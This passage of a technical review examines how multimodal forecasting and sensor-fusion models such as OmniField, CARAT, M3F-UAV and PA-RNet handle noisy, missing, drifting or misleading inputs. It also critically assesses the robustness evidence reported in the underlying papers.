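Much of this gain doesn't seem to come from exchange between modalities. In the rows for temperature alone, there is no other modality to exchange with, yet OmniField's error is still 19% lower than mid fusion's. Repeated processing seems to help by itself, perhaps because it adds layers to the network. Removing the repeated rounds also raised the squared error more than sevenfold in an experiment on reconstructing small photographs, where the photographs were the only modality.

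In the same rows, OmniField's temperature error rises by 43% without humidity and wind readings, but its wind error rises by only 3%. A model could therefore ignore both the humidity and wind sensors and still forecast wind almost as well, so stable wind forecasts under noise would be very weak evidence of routing.

### What the presence mask can and can't flag

OmniField's presence mask has one flag per modality, which is 1 if at least one reading of that modality arrived and 0 if none did. The model sets an absent modality's features to zero and the attention scores of its tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives those tokens a weight of exactly zero. The second step is needed because the model adds the summary z to every token after zeroing the features, which turns the zeros into copies of z. Training leaves out any target with no recorded value, so the model never learns from filled-in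 values.

Valencia and colleagues used the mask on US air-quality records of six pollutants from 1,048 sites, without filling the gaps left as the available stations and pollutants changed from day to day. Increasing the number of pollutants from two to six lowered the error by about 4% for ozone and 9% for fine particles, according to a table that seems to list OmniField under an earlier name. The records had already passed the Environmental Protection Agency's quality assurance, so the experiment mostly tests how the model handles missing readings rather than wrong ones.

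The flag stays at 1 when a value is wrong, because the reading still arrived. It also stays at 1 if 431 of the 432 thermometers fail and one keeps reporting. Valencia and colleagues mention "presence/quality masks" in their conclusion, but their equations define only a presence mask, and nothing else in the model's input indicates how reliable a reading is.

### The noise test

Valencia and colleagues then tested whether the exchange makes the model robust to noise. For each sample of the climate data, they chose one or two of the three modalities at random and added normally distributed noise to them, leaving the rest clean. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times that of the modality's readings in the sample.

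If the random choice is even, each modality is noisy in half of the samples. A model therefore can't do well by permanently ignoring one of them, as it might in a test that always corrupts the same input.

Valencia and colleagues plot error against noise level for OmniField and for mid fusion. OmniField's error stays nearly flat for all three targets. Mid fusion's error rises steadily for temperature and humidity and becomes large at the highest noise level. For wind, it dips slightly under weak noise before rising. They conclude that the exchange "routes information through cleaner channels and suppresses corrupted ones", while mid fusion amplifies noise from one modality and spreads it to the features all modalities share.

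#### Noise in training or in the forecast

It is unclear whether the noisy readings were in the training data or the test inputs. Noise in the test inputs would imitate sensors that fail while the model is in use, whereas noise in the training data alone would test whether the model can learn from noisy records and then forecast well from clean ones.

Two statements in the paper suggest that the noise was added during training. Valencia and colleagues write of the test, "Evaluation uses clean inputs and targets." They also attribute the dip in mid fusion's wind error to small perturbations "during training", which discourage the model from fitting the quirks of single stations and so lower its error on clean test data.

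Other statements suggest that the test inputs were noisy. Valencia and colleagues introduce the experiment as a test of robustness to corrupted inputs, and they report that OmniField "remains near its clean-input accuracy", which would be a strange comparison if every test input were clean. The abstract refers to performance "under heavy simulated sensor noise". They kept that phrase for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), so the published abstract still suggests that the sensors are faulty when the model makes its forecast.

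The statements that point to training are more specific, and the size of the noise supports them. If air temperatures near the ground have a standard deviation of 15 K across the globe, which is plausible, each noisy thermometer would have a random error of about 30 K at the highest noise level. If the errors are independent, a model would have to average 900 thermometers in places with the same temperature to reduce the error to 1 K, but the whole globe has only 432. If the test inputs were noisy, OmniField would have to forecast temperature in half of the samples almost entirely from humidity, wind and location, and still come close to its clean error of 1.07 K. That is hard to believe, because just leaving out humidity and wind raises the error to 1.53 K.

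Results from SCENT, the earlier single-modality model, also make it doubtful that OmniField's error would stay flat under noisy test inputs. Park and colleagues multiplied every value in a fluid-flow simulation by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, then trained and tested SCENT on this noisy version and on a clean one. Its relative squared error was 0.025 on the clean data and 0.208 on the noisy data, about eight times as high. It isn't clear whether the noisy version's targets were noisy too. If they were, no model could have avoided part of the increase. SCENT also lacked the clean second modality that OmniField can use. Still, the noise was milder than in Valencia and colleagues' tests of OmniField, and it raised the error far more than they report.

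#### What a flat error would mean for routing

If the noise was only in training, the rise in mid fusion's error can't come from noise passing into the forecast, because the test inputs contained none. The earlier example, in which thermometer A was noisy in half of the training data, suggests that the model instead learned to make less use of healthy readings. In that example, a fixed compromise weight raised the error on healthy readings from 0.8 to 1.43. If A's variance in the noisy examples were 25 instead of 9, the error would be 2.39, even though the healthy readings would be just as good.

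A model that recognises noise and adjusts its weights would avoid this loss, and its error on clean readings would stay at 0.8 however noisy the training data were. OmniField's curve is similarly flat, while mid fusion's resembles that of the compromise. Although the test inputs were clean, this is indirect evidence that OmniField can distinguish noisy readings from clean ones, at least when the noise resembles that in training.

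That is still not evidence of routing. The test inputs were clean, so nobody observed what the trained model does when a modality is noisy. It might fall back on each location's usual climate instead of relying more on the other two modalities. OmniField might also lose less accuracy than mid fusion because its repeated rounds make it a stronger network, as they seem to do with a single modality.

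If the noise was in the test inputs after all, the flat curve would be much stronger evidence that the model discounts noisy readings, because it could hardly have kept its accuracy without doing so and drawing on the clean modality. Publishing the test code, or the error for each combination of training and test noise, would show which experiment was run.

Valencia and colleagues did not measure, in either case, how much the forecast relies on each modality. They don't report attention weights for noisy and clean inputs, and they didn't test how far the forecast moves when one modality's readings are shifted. They also don't separate samples with noisy temperature readings from those with noisy humidity or wind readings. A full set of controls would include all three analyses.

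### Faults that the test leaves out

Valencia and colleagues motivate the experiment with outliers, dropouts and calibration drift, which are common faults in sensor networks, but the experiment includes none of them. It only adds noise, yet their conclusion also cites it as evidence of stability under missing inputs.

The omission matters most for drift. Noise that differs from sensor to sensor makes neighbouring thermometers give different readings, which OmniField can detect in a single snapshot. If a calibration error raises every thermometer by 3 °C, the differences between neighbours stay the same. The only signs left are temperatures that don't fit the humidity and wind readings or are unusual for their locations. Training on random noise does not teach the model to use either sign. Drift in a single thermometer would be easier to detect, as long as the sensors are close enough together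 for neighbours to have similar temperatures.

OmniField also gives a single value for each forecast, with no estimate of its uncertainty, so a user can't tell whether a fault has made the forecast less reliable. A later model from the same group, SOLID, does estimate uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Spatiotemporal Field Diffusion with Sparse Supervision*, Valencia, Luo and colleagues (2026) had SOLID generate 100 possible maps from the same readings and used the spread among them as the uncertainty. The spread was strongly correlated with the error and grew with distance from the nearest sensor.

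That pattern is reasonable when the sensors are accurate. But near a sensor that reads 3 °C too high, it could make the model most confident where it is most wrong. SOLID's experiments vary how many sensors report and where they are, but not whether their readings are correct. They also use one modality at a time, and SOLID leaves the extension to several modalities for future work.

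## Detecting a suspect stream and removing or weakening it

OmniField's presence mask can't flag a modality whose readings are wrong, but a separate detector could. The detector would also separate two questions that a gate combines: whether a stream is abnormal and whether the prediction can do without it. A gate may give a modality a low weight for either reason, and the weight doesn't show which.

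### What a wrong flag costs

In the earlier example, thermometers A and B have error variances of 1 and 4. The table gives the mean squared error after each possible action on A.

| Action on A | A healthy | A noisy (variance 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its weight of 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.92 |
| Weaken it to 0.31 | 2.01 | 2.77 |
| Remove it | 4 | 4 |

Removing A after a false alarm raises the error from 0.8 to 4, while missing a fault leaves it at 5.92 instead of 4. Whether removal lowers the average error therefore depends on how often A is faulty. If a detector catches every fault but also flags 5% of healthy readings, removing A at every flag helps only when A is faulty more than about 8% of the time. Weakening A helps from about 2%, because a false alarm adds less error and a correct flag prevents more.

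If the detector wrongly flags B and the model removes it, the error rises only from 0.8 to 1. This is the same mistake as with A, but the estimate depends much less on B. A detector that examines each stream by itself has no information about how much the estimate depends on that stream.

### How CARAT records reliance

*Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series* (Mohapatra, Sui and colleagues, 2026) presents CARAT, a method that makes the two decisions separately. CARAT is a form of test-time adaptation, in which a trained model keeps adjusting itself while in use. It works with classifiers that already accept missing modalities, such as MAESTRO.

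CARAT first changes how the classifier trains. Ordinary modality dropout hides every modality equally often, but CARAT sets a separate rate for each:

1. At each training step, it measures the size of the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the layer that first reads modality j.
2. Before each pass through the data, it averages the recent sizes and divides by their total over all M modalities, which gives a share rⱼ.
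3. During that pass, it hides modality j with probability pⱼ = min(p_cap, M × p_base × rⱼ).

The overall rate p_base rises after a warm-up, as in MAESTRO. With four modalities, an overall rate of 0.25 and shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the dropout rates are also 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training therefore drops the modalities with the largest gradients most often. CARAT stores the final rates as a record of how much the model relies on each modality.

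The gradient record measures reliance only indirectly, because a gradient measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in a layer's weights, not how much the output changes when the readings do. It can still be used to identify useless inputs. When Mohapatra and colleagues replaced up to three modalities with random noise throughout training, the final rates for those modalities were 0.01 or less.

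Other tests make the record look less dependable. Widening the first layer for the chest accelerometer eightfold raised the share of wrist temperature from 10% to 21%, while widening the temperature sensor's own layer eightfold raised it only to 15%. These shares vary a lot between training runs, so chance may explain much of the difference. The record also depends on the model. On the WESAD stress dataset, the chest ECG has a final rate of 0.80 in the ShaSpec classifier and 0.00 in MAESTRO.

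### How CARAT detects and handles suspect streams

CARAT's detector computes eleven features for each channel. Six summarise the error a small network, trained on clean recordings, makes when it rebuilds the signal from the lower half of its frequencies. The other five compare the signal's frequency content with the average for clean recordings. The reconstruction features are better at catching brief disturbances, and the frequency features are better at catching a loss of high frequencies.

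The detector then measures how far a modality's features lie from their average on clean data, accounting for how much they normally vary and move together. For a single feature φ with clean mean μ and standard deviation σ, this score is (φ − μ)²/σ², the same form as D² in the Kalman filter's check. The detector flags a modality when its score exceeds 95% of the scores for clean training data.

By design, about 5% of clean recordings from each modality exceed the threshold. If these false alarms were independent across WESAD's ten modalities, about 40% of completely clean samples would have at least one.

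CARAT next calculates the unflagged modalities' share of the total recorded reliance. If this share reaches a threshold, CARAT replaces every flagged modality with the missing-data symbol from training. Otherwise, it keeps the flagged modalities but multiplies their encoded features by factors between 0 and 1.

Suppose four streams have reliance shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. If the detector flags the third stream, the other three have a combined share of 0.8, so CARAT removes the third stream. If the detector flags the first two, the other two have a combined share of only 0.3, so CARAT weakens the flagged streams instead.

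Mohapatra and colleagues use a stricter threshold of 0.8 in their experiments. At that threshold, CARAT would weaken the first stream if it were the only suspect, since the others hold 0.6. The rule also treats all suspects alike. If the detector flags the first, second and fourth streams, CARAT weakens all three, although it could drop the fourth with little loss. But the rule needs no trial predictions, whereas trying every combination of ten suspect streams would take 1,024.

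#### Setting the weakening factors without labels

CARAT learns the weakening factors while in use, from batches of recordings without correct answers. For each batch, it adjusts the factors and some normalisation settings to reduce the entropy of the predicted class probabilities,

H = −(the sum over classes of p × ln p).

Samples with no flagged modality count more. CARAT then classifies the batch and resets the adjusted values before the next one. Lower entropy means a more confident prediction, though not always a more accurate one. With two classes, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69, while 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33.

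This objective doesn't transfer directly to forecasting a number, because a forecast such as 21 °C has no class probabilities. If the model outputs a normal distribution, the entropy depends only on the standard deviation, and shrinking it would reduce the entropy without improving the forecast. The detector and the removal rule don't use class probabilities and might transfer, but Mohapatra and colleagues tested them only in classification.

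### How much the choice between removing and weakening matters

The experiments cover four wearable-sensor datasets, three of physical activity and one of stress, and three classifiers: MAESTRO, ShaSpec and Flex-MoE. Mohapatra and colleagues simulated five types of corruption:

- zeros in place of 5% of the readings
- short stretches replaced with artificial waves
- clipped and compressed signals
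- weakened high frequencies
- noise that grows over the recording

The experiments compared CARAT with eight other adaptation methods, all starting from the same trained classifiers. Averaged over the 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, CARAT's F1 score was 1.58 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than that of EATA, the best of the other eight. Like CARAT, EATA reduces entropy, but it has no fault detector.

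Nearly all of this advantage comes from ShaSpec, where CARAT led EATA by 4.39 points, compared with 0.15 points with MAESTRO and 0.19 with Flex-MoE. On WESAD with MAESTRO, CARAT scored 0.63, below the 0.65 that the same classifier scored without adaptation. ShaSpec lost the most to corruption on every dataset, so it had the most to regain. This explains at most part of the difference, because Flex-MoE lost nearly as much on three of the datasets and gained almost nothing.

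Training may matter more than the choice made at inference. With 40% of modalities missing, training with CARAT's dropout rates raised F1 by an average of 14.5 points over each classifier's usual training. The rival methods also had this benefit, so it doesn't contribute to the 1.58-point difference. The result covers missing inputs, not corrupted ones.

#### Wrong flags and a reversed record

Mohapatra and colleagues changed one part of CARAT at a time, using ShaSpec on DaliaHAR, an activity dataset with five modalities. Each column of the table gives the F1 score when the named sensors are corrupted, and the last column averages the score over 50 combinations of sensors and corruption types.

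| Variant | Wrist accelerometer | Wrist temperature | All wrist sensors | 50 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARAT | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Always remove | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Always weaken | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| No detector | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Flags with errors | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Perfect flags | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Reversed reliance record | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

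Errors in the flags lowered performance by at most three points, and perfect flags raised it by at most one. Always weakening suspect streams did as well as CARAT on the 50 conditions and came within two points of it elsewhere. Most of CARAT's benefit over always removing suspect streams therefore comes from keeping them, not from choosing between removing and weakening.

A reversed record did worse in every column than always weakening the suspect stream. In ShaSpec's actual record, the wrist accelerometer holds about 27% of the total. The other streams hold 73%, which is below the 80% threshold for removal, so CARAT weakens the accelerometer instead. Reversing the record gives the accelerometer a small share, so CARAT removes it and scores 0.64, close to the 0.63 for always removing. An outdated record could cause the same mistake, which Mohapatra and colleagues list among the method's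 limitations.

Mohapatra and colleagues report that varying the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed F1 by less than 2%, which is hard to reconcile with the table. At 0.5, CARAT should remove the accelerometer whenever it is the only suspect, yet always removing suspects lowered the score by seven points in that test.

On PAMAP2, another activity dataset, always removing suspect streams lowered MAESTRO's F1 from 0.92 to 0.68, while with CARAT it stayed at 0.92. Some of those tests corrupt every modality, so always removing suspect streams can leave the classifier with no input. The 24-point drop therefore overstates how much removal hurts F1 when some sensors still work.

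#### The cost in computing

CARAT needed 9% fewer arithmetic operations than EATA and updated about half as many parameters, but it took 44% longer and used 37% more processor energy. On one dataset, MAESTRO took 435 milliseconds to process a batch of 64 samples without adaptation and 1,713 with CARAT. A faster version of the detector produced identical flags and cut this to 1,262 milliseconds. That is still nearly three times as long as the classifier alone, which could matter on a battery-powered device.

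### Deleting every failed modality

*M3F-UAV* (Gao, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler design that makes only the first decision. It combines camera images, depth maps, laser scans and radio-channel measurements to locate a drone and choose a radio beam for it. A small classifier for each modality labels its features as normal or failed, and the model removes every modality labelled as failed. The rest of the network can work with whatever remains because its training included missing modalities.

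The failure classifiers learn from examples of failure, unlike CARAT's detector, which learns only from clean data. Gao and colleagues simulated failure by blacking out the camera and depth images and by adding severe noise to the laser and radio data. They tested one failed modality at a time. The table shows how often the model chose the best beam, a classification task, averaged over four simulated scenes. With all modalities working, it chose the best beam 89.2% of the time.

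| Modality | Failed but kept (%) | Removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 53.6 | 81.9 |
| Depth | 52.0 | 84.7 |
| Laser scanner | 77.4 | 86.2 |
| Radio channel | 39.7 | 78.3 |

Removing the failed modality helps in every row, as expected when it carries almost no information. The last column also shows how much accuracy a false alarm would lose, since a deleted modality has no effect whether or not it was healthy. Wrongly deleting the radio channel would lower accuracy by 11 points on average, and from 86.0% to 53.5% in the scene at dusk. The model has no rule like CARAT's to prevent this.

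The test doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. The accuracies with the failure classifier almost exactly match those of models that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned without the modality, so they seem to reflect removal after perfect detection.

It is less clear whether removing a failed laser scanner helped the model locate the drone. The error was 0.124 with the scanner left in. Gao and colleagues give two figures for the error without it, 0.105 and 0.135, and the second is worse than leaving the scanner in. They also trained the model to forecast the next radio-channel measurement, but they didn't test the failure classifier on that task.

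#### Filling in the missing features

A third option is to replace a suspect stream with an estimate. Shabanpour and colleagues use working road detectors to estimate the features of dead ones. On two road networks, this gave forecast errors 13.9% and 28.6% lower than using the same working detectors to estimate the missing readings.

The benefit depended on how much a network gained from combining detectors, and that gain ranged from 0.7% to 62.8% across five networks. An operator can measure the gain on complete data before anything fails. This measurement helps answer the second question, whether the forecast can do without a stream, for a whole network at once.

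### Using the true value as feedback

In forecasting, the true value eventually arrives, which provides feedback that CARAT lacks. At 6 p.m., an operator can compare the noon forecast for 1 to 6 p.m. with what happened and use the error to correct later forecasts.

A common design, described in *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026), keeps the trained forecaster fixed and adds a small learned correction to its output. The correction changes only after the true values arrive. *EvoST* (2026) follows the same rule for road networks that gain and lose sensors over the years.

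Some evaluations have broken this rule by updating models with values that hadn't yet occurred. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026), in *Training on the Future*, enforced the delay in the code of four published methods. The table gives the mean squared error of forecasts 24 steps ahead when the models are updated as soon as all 24 true values are known.

| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | Electricity | Traffic |
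|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | – |
| ELF | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | – | – |

All four published methods improved forecasts on ETTm1, a dataset from an electricity transformer. On the other datasets, their largest statistically significant improvement was 0.5%, and on each of them at least one method made forecasts significantly worse. ELF, a simple linear corrector that Fentazi and colleagues added for comparison, had the lowest error wherever they ran it. The researchers didn't inject sensor faults, so the table shows how the methods handle natural changes in the data.

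*Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) introduces ELF, which takes a weighted average of the forecasts from a large pretrained model and a small linear one, and shifts weight toward whichever has had smaller recent errors. A late-fusion model could use the same rule to lower the weight of its temperature forecaster after a run of bad forecasts.

The delay limits how quickly such weights can respond. If a thermometer fails at 9 a.m. and the model forecasts six hours ahead every hour, the first forecast affected by the failure can't be fully scored until 3 p.m. By then the model has issued six forecasts with the old weights. After a repair, the low weight would persist for a similar time. Scoring the first hour of each forecast as soon as it has passed would shorten the delay.

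Fentazi and colleagues observed this problem when choosing among seven versions of a forecast, six corrected and one unchanged. Always using the version with the smallest past error gave an error of 2.75 on ETTh2, compared with 1.29 for the uncorrected forecast. The selector kept using a version for up to 24 steps after that version had begun to fail. Taking the median of the seven gave an error of 1.17 and needs no feedback, but the median is wrong when most of the versions are wrong.

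A model can respond immediately when a forecast is missing altogether. *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions* (2025) describes a method that learns how to adjust the weights of the remaining forecasts when particular ones are missing. This works because it is known which forecasts are missing, as with a presence mask.

Feedback also requires a sound target sensor, or the correction will learn to reproduce that sensor's error.

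### Slow drift and a clean reference

A detector built on clean data flags readings that differ from that data by more than chance would explain. Slow drift starts well within the normal range. None of CARAT's five corruption types is a constant offset or a slow drift, so its results don't show how its detector would respond to either.

Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, studied such detectors on four simulated robots. A network predicted each robot's next sensor readings, and the detectors compared its errors with those from 300 clean steps. Hong then added a steadily growing offset to the velocity readings. The detectors almost never raised an alarm during the remaining 700 steps if the drift was below a certain rate, but almost always did if it was slightly above that rate.

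A larger network predicted the readings more accurately but didn't lower this threshold rate. Hong explains that the main detector divides each error by the normal scatter of errors, which also shrinks as the network improves. With a fast drift, a one-legged robot fell after an average of 25 steps, before any detector had responded, although it often fell even with almost no drift.

*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) reports a similar result for real-time drone control. As an offset in the motion sensor grew, the differences between predicted and measured values at first stayed within normal bounds. A separate measure of the control system's stability crossed its alarm threshold an average of 6.8 seconds before the flight became visibly unstable.

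Adding up small deviations over time can reveal a drift sooner than judging each reading separately. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated control tasks, suggests that gradual change suits methods such as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Let d(t) be the difference on day t between a thermometer and a sound neighbour, with a normal scatter of 1 °C. One version of CUSUM computes

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + d(t) − 0.5)

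and raises an alarm when S exceeds 5. Suppose the thermometer drifts upward by 0.02 °C a day. Ignoring the random scatter, a detector that flags single differences above 2 °C responds after 100 days. CUSUM responds on day 47, when the offset is 0.94 °C.

If an operator never updates the reference data, a detector built on winter readings may flag the first hot week of summer. But if the operator keeps replacing the data with recent readings, a slow drift becomes part of the reference and the detector can no longer detect it. A second instrument or an occasional calibration avoids this, because neither depends on the sensor's past readings.

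Delayed feedback suits slow drift better than sudden faults. A thermometer that drifts by 0.02 °C a day changes by only 0.005 °C in six hours, so a correction based on six-hour-old errors is still nearly right, as long as another instrument supplies the target. Longer delays are riskier when the data themselves are changing. On ETTh2, whose level shifts over time, waiting 96 hours for the true values instead of 24 raised COSA's error from 1.73 to 2.13. The forecaster that never adapted had an error of 1.37.

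## Telling routing apart from ignoring an input

If a researcher adds more and more noise to one thermometer's readings and the forecast error stays the same, the model may be routing, which means relying less on that thermometer and more on other inputs as the noise increases. But the model may never have used the thermometer, or it may have so many similar inputs that one bad reading hardly matters.

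In a made-up example, a town has 100 thermometers, all exact when healthy. Three models forecast that the 6 p.m. temperature will equal the noon temperature. Unpredictable weather changes between those times give each model a mean squared error of 4. The switching model uses thermometer A but switches to thermometer B when A's readings scatter. The ignoring model always uses B. The averaging model uses the mean of all 100.

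| Model | Error, A healthy | Error, A noisy (variance 9) | Effect of adding 1 °C to a healthy A | Effect of adding 1 °C to a noisy A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 °C | 0 |
| Ignoring | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Averaging | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.01 °C | 0.01 °C |

The three error curves are the same to two decimal places. The averaging model gives A a weight of 0.01, so the noise adds only 9 × 0.01² = 0.0009 to its error. Only the last two columns distinguish the models.

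The switching model's error stays flat because B can fully replace A. When an input carries information that the others lack, even the best routing can't stop the error from rising. In the earlier example with two imperfect thermometers, the error of the model that adjusted its weights still rose from 0.8 to 2.77. A perfectly flat curve therefore suggests that the model didn't need the input.

### Replacing the text that a forecaster reads

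Forecasting with text allows an unusually clear test, because researchers can replace a report with an equally fluent one and leave every number unchanged. The correct forecast stays the same, as it does with a sensor fault. In classification, *Perceptual Score* (2021) measures how much a model relies on a modality by swapping that modality's content between examples and recording how much accuracy drops.

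*Semantics or Structure?* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of test to three forecasting models. All three had lower reported errors with text on Time-MMD, a benchmark that pairs series such as gasoline prices, flu cases and unemployment with passages from public reports. TaTS feeds encoded text to the forecasting network as extra channels. MM-TSFlib forecasts from the numbers and then adds a contribution from the text. Aurora is a large pretrained model whose forecasting layers attend to a short summary of the text.

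The researchers replaced the text in five ways:

- an empty string
- the same sentence everywhere, "Time series data point."
- text from another date in the same domain
- text from an unrelated domain, such as energy reports for a climate series
- a list of the true future values

The table shows the change in mean squared error, averaged over nine domains, four horizons and three random seeds. For TaTS and MM-TSFlib, the average also covers eight forecasting networks.

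| Text | Aurora | MM-TSFlib | TaTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | +0.02% | +0.05% | 0.00% |
| Constant | +0.03% | +0.16% | 0.00% |
| Another date | 0.00% | −0.01% | 0.00% |
| Another domain | −0.01% | −0.03% | 0.00% |
| True future values | +0.02% | −0.14% | 0.00% |
| Text path switched off | 0.00% | +1.87% | +7.55% |

Changing the text made almost no difference, but switching off the text path made MM-TSFlib and TaTS worse. Sridhar and colleagues traced the decline to a Time-MMD column of numerical forecasts that a language model derived from each series' own history. In its released code, TaTS averages this column equally with its own forecast, while MM-TSFlib gives the column a weight of 0.1. The usual switch for turning off the text also removes this column, so comparing results with the switch on and off wrongly attributes the column's contribution to the text.

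Setting the column to zero while keeping the text raised MM-TSFlib's error by 1.52%, close to the 1.87% increase from switching off both. The same change raised TaTS's error by 20%, but that figure is inflated because half of every forecast became zero, so the evidence about TaTS is less direct. Its 7.55% gain remained after every change of text, so the gain can't come from what the text means and most likely comes from the column.

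#### What the audit leaves open

Sridhar and colleagues retrained TaTS and MM-TSFlib on each altered version of the text, but tested Aurora on the altered text without retraining it. A model trained on meaningless text can learn to ignore it, so the results for TaTS and MM-TSFlib show only that real text brought no benefit. They don't show how a model trained on real text would react to false text. Only the Aurora test resembles a sensor that fails after training.

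TaTS and MM-TSFlib did not learn to use the correct answers even when their training text contained them. But their language models split numbers into fragments and may not represent how large the numbers are, so the researchers suggest that a phrase such as "a sharp rise is expected" would be a better test.

The averages also hide differences between domains. Errors on disaster and emergency grants are so large that they make up about 95% of each model's average. If Aurora's error on flu forecasts rose by 10%, its average would rise by only 0.2%. This matters little for TaTS, because its error rarely changed by more than 1% in any domain. MM-TSFlib's error sometimes rose or fell by more than 10% in a single domain. These changes could be chance variation between training runs, but they don't rule out some use of the text.

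Aurora's last result is suspicious because switching off its text left the error exactly the same in every domain, even though empty text changed the error by 3.5% in the economic domain. The switch may not have worked in those runs. That wouldn't affect the results from the five text replacements, which are still good evidence that Aurora makes little use of the text on this benchmark.

#### Why a model may leave text unused

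Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Text Actually Help?*, found separately that the text branches of MM-TSFlib and TaTS produce nearly the same output whatever the text. They attribute this to training, where the network can reduce its error fastest by improving its use of the numbers, because a series' past is usually a strong guide to its future. In one example, the gradient reaching MM-TSFlib's text branch fell within 500 training steps to about a hundredth of that reaching the numerical network.

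The data may also be a cause, because a forecaster can't learn much from reports whose encodings are almost identical. Sridhar and colleagues found that the language models' encodings of consecutive reports had average cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

Nguyen and colleagues train the text branch to predict the errors of a numbers-only forecast, so that the text contributes. They split those errors into a smooth trend, rapid noise and sudden events, and train the branch on the trend and events. Their model, REST-TS, had a lower error than a numbers-only model in 35 of 36 comparisons. Removing the text also changed its forecasts more than those of TaTS or MM-TSFlib. This suggests that training was at least part of the problem. But removing the text doesn't test whether its meaning matters, since the model could be using slowly changing reports only to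 identify the period. Swapping reports between dates would test whether the meaning matters.

If a model relies on what its text means, replacing a true report with an unrelated one should change its forecasts. But the model may rely on the text because of a flaw in the data. *Fidel-TS* (2025) warns that text collected after the event may state the value to be predicted or include information published later. A model that copied such an answer would do worse after a swap, even though it had not learned to forecast from reports.

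Routing also requires the model to rely less on text that is wrong, so reliance on text is not enough to show it. *Multi-Modal Time Series Prediction via Mixture of Modulated Experts* (Zhang, Maatouk and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that hint at routing. Its model uses text to choose among subnetworks and adjust their outputs. Financial reports nearly halved the percentage error in one stock-price forecast, while misleading text did little harm in other cases. These are single examples, and the misleading text may have done little harm because text had little influence on those forecasts.

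### PA-RNet's filter for noisy text

PA-RNet is a forecaster built specifically to handle bad text. Liu, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *PA-RNet*, originally had a small network estimate the noise in the encoded text and subtract it. In a revised design, the model computes a correction in four steps:

1. It compresses the encoded text e with two learned matrices.
2. It applies a Fourier transform, which separates slow variation from fast variation.
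3. It keeps mainly the low frequencies and reverses the transform, which gives a correction Ψ(e).
4. It adds the correction to the original encoding, giving e + Ψ(e).

An attention layer then uses the numerical readings to select from the corrected text, and a forecasting network combines the selected text with the readings. The revised design also has a gate that subtracts suspected noise from the readings.

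The correction is meant to cancel noise, which Liu and colleagues assume is mostly high-frequency. But as written, the correction contains only low frequencies, so adding it to the original text can't cancel high-frequency noise. Later layers would have to remove that noise.

#### A limit on how far text can move the forecast

Liu and colleagues prove that a change in the encoded text can move the forecast by no more than a fixed multiple of that change:

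change in forecast ≤ L_F × L_A × (1 + L_Ψ) × change in e.

Here L_F, L_A and L_Ψ are the largest factors by which the forecasting network, the attention layer and the correction can multiply a change in their inputs. If they are 2, 1 and 0.5, the multiple is 3, so changing the encoded text by 0.2 changes the forecast by at most 0.6. The proof assumes all three are finite, which is usual for neural networks whose inputs stay within a fixed range.

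A model that ignores text also satisfies this bound. Its forecast depends only on the numbers, so changing the text doesn't move it at all. By this standard, ignoring the text is the most robust behaviour possible. Routing also requires the model to respond differently to true and false reports, but the bound applies equally to both. If it keeps a false storm warning from moving the forecast much, it also limits the effect of a true warning with a similar encoding.

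The bound doesn't show that the filter helps, either. Without the correction, the multiple would be L_F × L_A, and adding the correction never makes it smaller. A second proof concludes that the correction lowers the expected error, but it assumes that the correction has already removed part of the noise and that this makes the forecast less variable.

#### Results with altered text

In the original experiments, Liu and colleagues altered 30% to 90% of the text entries in Time-MMD by inserting irrelevant phrases, shuffling words or adding contradictions. PA-RNet had a lower average error than TaTS in eight of the nine domains. The table gives the mean squared error in three of them.

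| Domain | Model | 30% altered | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | TaTS | 0.967 | 1.091 | 0.963 | 0.962 |
| Climate | PA-RNet | 0.941 | 0.953 | 0.931 | 0.959 |
| Health | TaTS | 1.037 | 1.064 | 1.092 | 0.968 |
| Health | PA-RNet | 1.051 | 0.914 | 0.966 | 0.917 |
| Environment | TaTS | 0.275 | 0.276 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Environment | PA-RNet | 0.274 | 0.270 | 0.278 | 0.272 |

Neither PA-RNet nor TaTS gets steadily worse as more of the text is altered. In six of the nine domains, PA-RNet's error was lower with 90% of the text altered than with 30%. If the model depended on the meaning of the text, its error should usually have risen. TaTS has no noise filter, yet its error often changes about as little. The audit's explanation for TaTS, that the text's content makes no difference, could also apply to PA-RNet.

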